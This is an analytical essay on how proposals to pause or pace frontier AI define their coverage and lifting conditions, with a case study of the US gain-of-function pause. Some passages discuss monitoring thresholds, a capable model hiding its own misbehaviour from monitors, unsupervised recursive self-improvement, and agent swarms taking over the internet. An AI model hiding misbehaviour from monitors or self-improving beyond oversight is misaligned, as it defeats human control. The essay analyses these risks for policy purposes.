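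The thresholds also differ in their consequences. Under the 2025 versions, OpenAI's upper threshold required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while its lower one required better security. The companies made these promises themselves and could rewrite them. The thresholds are also hard to apply. An entry-level researcher does more than write code, so even the 80% figure doesn't show that Anthropic has automated that job. Google DeepMind's speed threshold seems closer to being met, if Amodei's account of the past few months is right.

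### Slower progress instead of a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation, a process called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He therefore argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, though he did not mean that they should halt training.

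Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that time to learn about the risks of powerful agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Present models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

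In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already called for tools to "pace the frontier". The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, take it to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of ability appear.

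The most literal version would cap the improvement of the best model over a given period. If C(t) is its ability in year t and r is the permitted gain, then

C(t + 1) − C(t) ≤ r.

With r set at ten points a year on Epoch's index, developers could go from the November record of 174 to 184 after one year and 194 after two. Such a rule doesn't permanently forbid any level of ability. If superintelligence began at 200 points, developers could legally reach it in 2.6 years.

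Neither of Amodei's two proposals on speed directly limits this quantity. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that one would moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". But the mechanism he favours is a series of ability thresholds. A government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This rule limits ability relative to safety, so its effect on speed depends on how quickly safety improves. If safety research stalled, progress would stop completely, which would amount to a pause, but if it went well, ability could rise as fast as before.

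### What a waiting period limits

Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

Suppose research speed depends entirely on the best model available, and doubles every 120 days as models improve. A 60-day wait would leave researchers using a model that is 60 days behind, so they would work at about 71% of the speed possible without the wait. If speed doubled every 60 days, the same wait would cut it by half. The rule therefore slows research more when AI improves faster, which is probably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor.

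But a waiting period doesn't keep humans involved. After 60 days, a model could build its successor alone, and this could happen about six times a year. The British bill instead bans unsupervised research at any speed. Under Amodei's proposal, supervision would have to come from his other principles, such as mandatory testing and outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

The wait also applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Enforcement would also need access to data centres. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors. He wants companies to report how they use their compute, and independent auditors to check the reports.

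Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

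Forecasters expect modest effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long each measure would delay several milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) does the same for superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) analyses a different rule, which would let companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable.

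| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
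| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year to runaway AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. But they suggest that the waiting period Amodei proposes would add much less than the extra year or two he wants. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Postponing one pretraining run causes even less delay if all other research continues. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter has the same weakness, because it would have stopped training but let labs keep looking for better methods.

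A cap on the share of compute used for capability research gives a regulator a number to check. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company reduces capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. But an accountant would have to decide what counts as capability research, and a company whose total compute doubles could do twice as much of it without exceeding the cap.

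The economist Li Gan questions whether capability research should be cut. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving compute from serving customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on the assumption that more compute produces more safety knowledge. The model also requires the regulator to meet a deadline for every advance in ability, which rules out the long delays that many supporters of a pause want.

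### A limit that rises with people

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure, but gives no figure for the first limit.

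If H is the ability of people and k is the lead that AI may have over them, the rule is

C ≤ H + k,

where H and k can both rise. The 2023 letter's limit stays at GPT-4 whatever happens to people. The 2025 statement does compare AI with people, so its line would also rise if they became more able, but it forbids any significant lead until scientists and the public agree to lift the ban. OpenAI would permit superintelligence and limit how far ahead it gets.

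Suppose the best humans score 100 on some scale and a ten-point lead is significant. The 2025 statement would then forbid a model that scores 120, while a rule with k = 30 would allow it. If better safety methods later raise k to 60, a model that scores 150 also becomes legal, even though its score and the best human score haven't changed.

Perplexity could at most measure the AI's side of this comparison, since it isn't a sensible test of people. Another reason to measure people without AI is that if H includes people who use it, the limit can rise with each new model. Suppose a person working with a model performs 90% as well as the model alone, and k is 20. Starting with a model at 100, the limit for the next one is 0.9 × 100 + 20 = 110. If each model reaches its limit, the next limits are 119 and about 127. The steps shrink, and the limit never passes 200. But if a person with a model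 does as well as the model alone, each limit is 20 points above the last, and there is no ceiling.

OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a more practical question than whether a system outperforms all humans. An inspector could hide 1,000 harmful actions in records of a model's work and count how many the monitors found. A company might have to catch 990 before training a stronger model. The result depends on the monitors as well as the model, much as the British definition of superintelligence depends on the country's defences. A very able model that reasons in plain English could pass while a weaker one with unreadable reasoning failed. This threshold is therefore closer to what worries OpenAI than a limit on distance from human ability would be. Its weakness is that a capable model may hide its own misbehaviour better than an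 inspector can hide a test case.

### Whether flexible limits bind anyone

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes is right about the practical effect, since no company would have to change its plans until somebody fills these gaps.

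Amodei's proposals are more definite, and he would make them law because he thinks one defecting company could endanger everyone. They still leave a lot to judgement. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Regulators under pressure to let work continue might approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before any model reached the threshold. Rivals would find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is a sacrifice they can see.

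The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even the definite part is trivial. He assumes six more generations of Claude before humans lose control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if no research happens during any of them. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop without waiting for its competitors.

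The main objection to fixed limits is that they go out of date. A limit set at GPT-4's level would now cover models that run on a phone, and better algorithms have weakened every compute ceiling. Fixed limits can also be too strict. Westover acknowledges that a rule based on safety arguments might halt progress for too long. A permanent ban could do the same if the banned level later turned out to be safe. Leicht finds pacing attractive because it allows development to speed up or slow down as security and resilience change.

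This reply justifies revising a limit, but not leaving out the number. The British precautions would be both flexible and binding, because the minister would have to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months, and breaking them in the meantime would be an offence. Westover's stopgaps are also definite, and include a six-month wait before using new models for AI research and a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for such research. The ban would go out of date much as the GPT-4 line did, since companies would be limited to increasingly old models. The wait would stay current because each new model would have its own six-month wait.

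## How the definition decides when a pause can be lifted

Most pauses end when a *lifting condition* is met, unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date. The lifting condition is whatever must be true before the forbidden work may resume. *Coverage*, the set of systems and activities that a pause forbids, determines who has to meet that condition and what evidence would satisfy it. If the condition doesn't match the coverage, a pause can become impossible to lift, or it can end in practice while formally staying in force.

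### The conditions in full

| Rule | What must happen before work resumes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | At least six months pass | The labs, or governments if they impose a moratorium |
| 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, advanced AI | A new regulator is running, with clear rules and a way to review models | The regulator |
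| Sanders–Casar bill, superintelligence | No condition; the ban is permanent | Congress, by changing the law |
| Draft treaty, compute ceilings | The treaty's technical body proposes a new number | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Draft treaty, the whole ban | No fixed condition; the drafters suggest several | The United States and China, by consensus |

The only firm term the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set for the pause in its 2023 letter was a length of six months. FLI wanted labs to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence should be greater for systems with larger potential effects. But FLI made neither the protocols nor this confidence a condition for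 ending the pause, so labs could have resumed training after six months without having written any protocols.

The standard for those protocols, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", resembles the one prosecutors must meet in criminal law. The letter would put the burden of proof on the developer, so any serious doubt about a system's safety would count against the developer. A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a precedent, but these require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster might pass the OECD's test if its benefits were large enough, but it would probably fail the letter's.

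In the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the prohibition is "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. This wording makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban after both were met. The statement doesn't require proof of safety, despite Dean Ball's phrase "until proven safe", because scientists can agree without proof.

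The Sanders–Casar bill requires only a working regulator with rules and a review process before its temporary pause can end. After that, Cappelletti reports, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Congress could meet this condition within a year even if safety research had made no progress, or fail to meet it for ten years because of a budget dispute. An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill's text as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

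MIRI's draft treaty has unlimited duration. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the pause: an alignment research field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

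The treaty's numerical limits are easier to change than the ban. The technical body can propose a new compute ceiling at any time. If delay would be dangerous, its Director-General can impose one immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. All parties meet every three years to review how the treaty is working.

### A ban that nobody asks to lift

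A prohibition that covers only superintelligence may never reach the point where anyone has to meet its conditions. The argument has three premises:

1. The conditions matter only to someone who wants to develop superintelligence.
2. Unless the law names another judge, the developer decides whether its project fits that description.
3. A developer loses a great deal by admitting that it fits.

Developers will deny that their systems are superintelligent. The ban then formally remains in force while labs build the same systems under other names, and no one ever has to show that the systems are safe or win public support for them.

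The first premise follows from the statement's wording, and some recent evidence supports the second. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. There was no agreed test that could confirm or refute his claim. The label was good publicity and carried no penalty. If it carried 20 years in prison, a company would surely find reasons to say its model didn't qualify.

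Companies' voluntary promises to halt have a similar weakness, because each company judges for itself when the condition for halting has been met. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology outgrows their ability to operate it safely, and one by Anthropic to pause if its models outpace its safeguards.

The third premise is weaker, because a false denial is risky too. Employees can report it, and a court may later see the company's test results. But the ban fails if even one capable developer takes that risk.

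The best reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. thezvi similarly reads the 2025 statement as requiring anyone building something that could plausibly be a superintelligence to make a strong case for it first.

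A rule that assigns the burden of proof must still specify when it applies. If it applies to any system that "might plausibly be a superintelligence", a developer can deny that as well. The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised training run above its compute limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer claims. The argument therefore succeeds against the 2025 statement as written, but not against a ban that applies under conditions outsiders can check. But such a ban would also cover many systems nowhere near superintelligence, and their developers will want permission to continue.

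### Conditions written for a different system

Suppose a law prevents superintelligence by banning training runs far smaller than any that might produce it, and takes its conditions for lifting the ban from the 2025 statement. A lab that wants to train a translation model slightly above the limit might have to show one of three things.

- **Superintelligence can be developed safely.** This would make the lab solve the hardest problem in the field before it could improve its translations.
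- **This model is safe.** That is a sensible requirement, but neither of the statement's conditions mentions it.
- **This model will not be a superintelligence.** Proving this requires a reliable forecast of the model's abilities. The treaty's drafters chose a compute ceiling precisely because nobody can make one.

The treaty partly solves this problem by letting its technical body authorise larger runs for safety testing, for uses such as medicine and driverless cars, and for anything else the Director-General considers safe. The exception for safety testing also partly answers Ball, who could not see how research would continue under the 2025 statement. These exceptions suit a specialised system such as the translation model, but they are much less useful for a general-purpose language model. It could be authorised only under the last exception, and the treaty sets no standard for what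 the Director-General should consider safe.

Staged lifting deals with the mismatch more directly. A drafter would set a series of rising ceilings, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each with its own condition for moving to the next. To move from L₁ to L₂, developers would need to show that models up to L₂ are safe, without having to show anything about superintelligence. FLI's 2023 letter contains the basic idea, since it calls for more confidence as a system's potential effects grow. The Sanders–Casar bill has two tiers, but only the lower one includes a way to lift the pause.

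Scher and colleagues describe six stages, the first four of which lead up to the treaty and its restrictions. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and the other problems, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence. They set no intermediate ceilings between the last two stages, although the technical body could create them by raising the limits gradually.

Small steps also accumulate risk. Imagine that regulators raise the ceiling a thousandfold in six equal steps, each allowing runs about 3.2 times as large as before. If they have a 2% chance at each step of approving a model that causes a catastrophe, the total risk is

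1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Stages reduce the danger only if regulators learn enough from each one to make fewer mistakes at the next. The drafters doubt that regulators would learn enough, because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A stage may also be impossible to reverse, since nobody can recall a model once its parameters are on the internet. Staged lifting therefore gives the applicant a sensible question to answer, but it makes the last step only slightly easier.

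### Which system is "it"?

Scientists can't agree that "it" will be done safely unless they have the same system in mind. Suppose that 70 of 100 experts think a superintelligence that only answers questions could be built safely, but only 20 think the same of one that acts on its own for months. A survey about "superintelligence" could then find anything from 20% to 70% agreement, depending on which system the experts imagine. Only the higher figure could count as broad consensus.

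Safety also depends on who does the work. Experts might trust one careful lab with a particular design but expect disaster from a rival with poor security. The 2025 statement has a single prohibition, so a consensus about the careful lab's project could lift the ban for both labs.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out what stronger evidence than a survey would involve. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. A *guaranteed safe* AI system needs three things besides the system itself:

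- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification, ideally in the form of a proof that others can check.

In simplified form, the verifier tries to establish that

P(A violates S, according to M) ≤ ε,

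where A is the AI system, S the specification, M the world model and ε the highest acceptable probability of failure. The proof takes all four as given. If one of them is wrong, the proof may be flawless and the system still dangerous.

For example, suppose a program controls a hospital drug pump. The specification limits the patient to 5 milligrams an hour, and the world model describes how the pump responds to commands. A verifier proves that the program will never exceed the limit. Then a nurse loads a double-strength bottle, which the world model didn't include, and the patient gets 10 milligrams an hour even though the proof has no error.

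All of this is much harder for superintelligence. If the ban has worked, A doesn't exist yet. S requires a definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit is difficult to formalise. M should cover every relevant future effect of a system that may find strategies no human has thought of, so they recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible. ε is the amount of risk to accept, which they want society to decide by collective deliberation. That is close to the statement's second condition, public buy-in.

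Testing can't easily replace such a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures are independent, that test gives about 63% confidence in the bound, and 95% confidence would take three million miles. Even then, the result may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. They also point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. People might not get a second trial with a superintelligence that could disempower humanity.

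thezvi doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. This is less of a disagreement than it sounds, because ε doesn't have to be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't get there by proving that bridges in general are safe. They learned to show that a given bridge would carry a given load, which suggests that regulators should license particular AI designs and not wait for a verdict on superintelligence as a whole.

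Someone has to specify the design, the acceptable effects and the acceptable risk for each licence. A standing body could do this and revise its definitions as the technology changed. The treaty's technical body is one candidate, and the American regulator, with its board of expert advisers, is another. But a body that interprets "superintelligence" could end the ban by narrowing the definition, without scientific consensus or public support, or keep the ban going forever by broadening it. The American and Chinese vetoes in the treaty protect against a premature end to the ban but make an endless one more likely, since either country could block a safe project because it would benefit the other. Requiring the same procedure for changing a definition as for lifting the ban would at least prevent the body from using a new definition to bypass the conditions for lifting it.

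### What builds up behind the line

A pause also changes what developers can do when it ends. If people keep making AI chips and improving training methods during the pause, a fixed threshold will either restrict developers less each year or allow a larger jump in capability when governments lift it.

Suppose the chips available for the largest run multiply by g each year, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by a. After T years, the largest possible run is worth

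(g × a)ᵀ

times as much as at the start. If chips double every year and methods improve threefold, as Scher and colleagues assume, five years give 6⁵, or 7,776.

Under a compute ceiling, developers can immediately use better methods to train more capable models, and only their extra chips go unused. A limit on ability prevents them from using better methods or extra chips to train a more capable model, so both accumulate. The figures below are multiples of compute at the start of the pause, for a developer who was then exactly at the limit.

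| Type of pause | Gain permitted during the pause | Jump when the limit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling, five years | 243 | 32 |
| Ability limit, five years | None | 7,776 |
| The same, with research slowed to a quarter | None | 126 |
| The same, with slower research and no new chips | None | 4 |
| Ability limit, six months | None | 2.4 |

The pattern doesn't depend on the chip growth rate, which is only an illustration. A limit on ability blocks the same abilities for as long as it lasts, so all the progress it held back can arrive at once when it is lifted. A compute ceiling lets some progress through during the pause, which leaves less to arrive at the end. Very little would have built up under either kind of limit during the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

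The treaty's ceiling starts well below what existing chips can do. In a month, one Microsoft data centre could already perform about 480 times the permitted amount of computation. Removing the ceiling in one step would therefore cause a large jump in computation even if nobody had made a new chip during the pause.

This argument depends on chips and methods improving during the pause, and a broad enough pause can prevent much of that. Scher and colleagues would restrict research and track chips for this reason. They also considered getting rid of existing chips and chip factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others far more time to react. But the drafters kept the chips so that people could go on using present AI systems.

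A country could also free its accumulated capacity from the pause without any formal lifting, because it may leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which is a strong safeguard on paper. But the drafters concede that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, and it's hard to see who would make the United States or China surrender their data centres.

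Scheduled review is the natural way to correct a limit that becomes outdated. But if methods improve threefold a year, they will improve 27-fold between the treaty's three-yearly conferences, or 216-fold if they improve sixfold a year. The technical body would therefore have to do most of the reviewing between conferences, by testing models trained under the ceiling and proposing lower limits when they became too capable. The 30-day rule weakens this process, because either the United States or China can undo an emergency reduction by withholding its approval. A drafter could reverse the default so that the ceiling falls every year unless both countries agree to keep it. When the pause is lifted, raising the ceiling in small steps would be safer than removing it, because regulators could choose the size of each jump.

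### What the public would be buying into

Measuring strong public buy-in, the 2025 statement's second condition, requires a question to put to the public. Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals on its own and can "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". "Superhuman AI" systems "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The second description, which is close to the one in FLI's statement, includes outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems as examples. Respondents also read that critics warned of "extreme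 risks", that supporters expected "enormous benefits", and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) breaks down opposition to expert-level AI, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* does the same for superhuman AI.

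| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The first two rows add up to 57% and 64%, so the choice of term changes total opposition by only seven points, but it matters more for lifting a pause. People who want a technology never to exist won't support it just because scientists declare it safe. If nobody in the "never" group changed their mind and everyone in the other three rows was persuaded, support would reach 79% for expert-level AI but only 66% for superhuman AI. A government that interpreted "strong" as two-thirds could then lift a ban on expert-level AI but would fall just short for superhuman AI. Opinions could shift in either direction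 during a long pause.

Later accounts of the poll blurred the distinction between "never" and "not yet". Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed that superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is "provably safe and controllable". But respondents had read about "superhuman AI", the "not yet" option required confirmation rather than proof, and nearly half of the 64% had chosen "never". At one point, the Future of Life Institute also described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for "scientific agreement", which resembles the statement's first condition but wasn't the survey option.

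The same poll found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. These were separate questions, and at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. Many people evidently don't see a sharp difference between stopping and going slowly, so a poll may not show which they would accept.

Respondents' knowledge about AI mattered more than the choice between the two terms. When Bryson Gillette grouped respondents by how well they knew what existing AI could do, 72% of the best-informed group opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the least-informed. The groups also differed in age and education, so the poll doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them more cautious. But it also gives no reason to expect a public education campaign to increase support for superhuman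 AI.

The alternative a poll offers can matter even more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. The ban's threshold is relative, like the one in the 2023 letter. The ban won 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. In a third question, which offered no alternative policy, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Campaigners could cite the 82% to defend keeping a ban, and companies could cite the 66% to argue for replacing it with standards.

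A government could reduce this problem by fixing the wording before the pause begins and repeating the same poll every year. It would do better to let elected representatives decide, as the data-centre bill does, because a legislature votes on a definite text and voters can punish its members for the result. But a legislature may end a pause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as lobbying or a recession. A drafter could therefore require both a vote and a finding by the standing body.

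### A lab asks to go slightly over the limit

Suppose a lab wants to train a general-purpose model that takes 20% more compute than the limit allows.

If the 2023 letter's limit is GPT-4's training compute, the lab must wait until the six months are over. It can then go ahead without anyone's approval, except perhaps its competitors', because the letter names no one to apply to. If the labs have written their shared protocols by then, independent experts should audit whether the lab follows them, but the letter doesn't specify what happens if it fails the audit.

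The 2025 statement has no compute limit, so a lab has to compare its planned model with the description of superintelligence. Suppose a lab expects its model to beat all humans at 90% of cognitive tasks. It could decide that this isn't "essentially all" and start training. A more scrupulous lab that expects 99% couldn't start, even with an excellent safety case for its own model, because the prohibition would remain until scientists agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and the public approved.

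Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same lab first waits for the regulator to open and write its rules. It can then train the model and apply for approval to deploy it. But if the regulator finds that the model exceeds human performance in most domains, the permanent ban applies regardless of the safety evidence. The lab would have been better off with a slightly weaker model, but it may not have known whether its model exceeded the threshold until training ended.

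The draft treaty forbids the run unless the technical body grants an exception. A lab building a medical system would have a fair chance of getting one if neither the United States nor China objected. This lab's model is general-purpose, so its best option is to cut the run by a sixth to meet the limit. It would still need written approval from both countries' inspectors and could use only approved techniques. Alternatively, the lab could wait until better methods, approved by the technical body, let it train an equally capable model within the limit. That would take two months if methods kept improving threefold a year, or eight months if the research restrictions slowed progress to a quarter of that rate.

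## Two pauses that were imposed and lifted

No government has yet imposed a general pause on AI, but two smaller pauses provide some evidence of what a pause covers in practice and how it is lifted. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government withheld funding from certain experiments on viruses, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its own research.

### Experiments that might make a virus worse

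Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it has. Much of it is harmless. For example, researchers breed flu strains that grow faster so that manufacturers can make vaccine from them. The argument in 2014 was about a small part of the field. In 2011, two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 made such work look riskier.

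The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014. Under the accompanying statement, agencies would not fund new projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses, unless they expected the tests to have that effect. The government also asked scientists who already had funding, public or private, to stop such work voluntarily.

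Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told The New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The head of a funding agency could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security. The wording of the pause caused trouble for MERS research. Ordinary mice don't catch the disease, so researchers who wanted to test treatments were adapting the virus to make mice ill. Mice are mammals, so the pause covered this work, although few people who worried about a man-made pandemic had it in mind. Exempting nearly half of the projects suggests that the original line was badly placed, though officials erred on the side of caution.

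The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, after a public review by an expert board and the National Academies. This condition was procedural, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because nobody had to show that the experiments were safe. Under White House guidance of January 2017, an agency could lift the pause by adopting a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted one on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

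### A new category at the end

The 2017 HHS framework required special review for work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*, a different category from the one used in 2014. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans, likely to be highly virulent, and the product of an enhancement. The framework excluded surveillance and vaccine production.

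For flu, SARS and MERS, this category was narrower than the pause's. An experiment that made a bat virus somewhat worse for mice could fall under the pause but not under the framework, if nobody expected the result to threaten humans. But the framework also applied to every other kind of pathogen, which the pause had not covered, so the usual description of it as narrower is only partly right.

Under the new definition of December 2017, a project could leave the restricted class without anyone reviewing its risks. The projects that remained in the class needed a favourable review, and the HHS group reviewed only three in its first few years. It approved two flu projects without announcing them, and the public learned of them from Science magazine in February 2019. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby complained that outsiders could not see the reviewers'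 reasons and so could not judge whether the reviewers had weighed the risks properly.

Both texts also relied on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had set no standard for it. One official might refer a project with a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus, while another waited for 50%. Judging projects one at a time makes this worse. If 20 projects each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one produces such a virus is about 64%, even though an official could reasonably call that result unlikely for each project.

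### The dispute over Wuhan

The best-known dispute about coverage concerns a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed about $600,000 of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers were combining parts of different bat coronaviruses to learn which ones might infect people. The HHS inspector general reconstructed what happened in a January 2023 audit.

In May 2016, staff at the NIH institute that funded the grant told EcoHealth that some of the planned work appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, partly because nobody had shown that the bat virus the researchers would build on could infect humans. In July the institute agreed, on the condition that the researchers stop and report at once if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was built from.

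Officials had therefore backed up a limit based on prediction with one based on measurement. This was sensible, since the prediction might be wrong, and in a later experiment mice infected with one of the combined viruses did become sicker than mice infected with the original. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 report and disputed that they showed the kind of growth NIH meant. The two sides disagreed about what to measure, so even a limit stated as a factor of ten didn't settle the dispute.

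By then the senator Rand Paul was accusing NIH of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Anthony Fauci, the head of the institute, denied. They were partly using different definitions. In his letter, Tabak used the 2017 category and said the work didn't meet it because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. In May 2024 he told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not the regulated one. NIH also says that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. That may well be right, but it concerns the origin of the pandemic, not whether the pause covered the work.

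The procedure behind the 2016 decision is hard to defend. The researchers who wanted to continue supplied the argument for doing so, and the institute that accepted it also wanted the results. The public saw the correspondence only years later.

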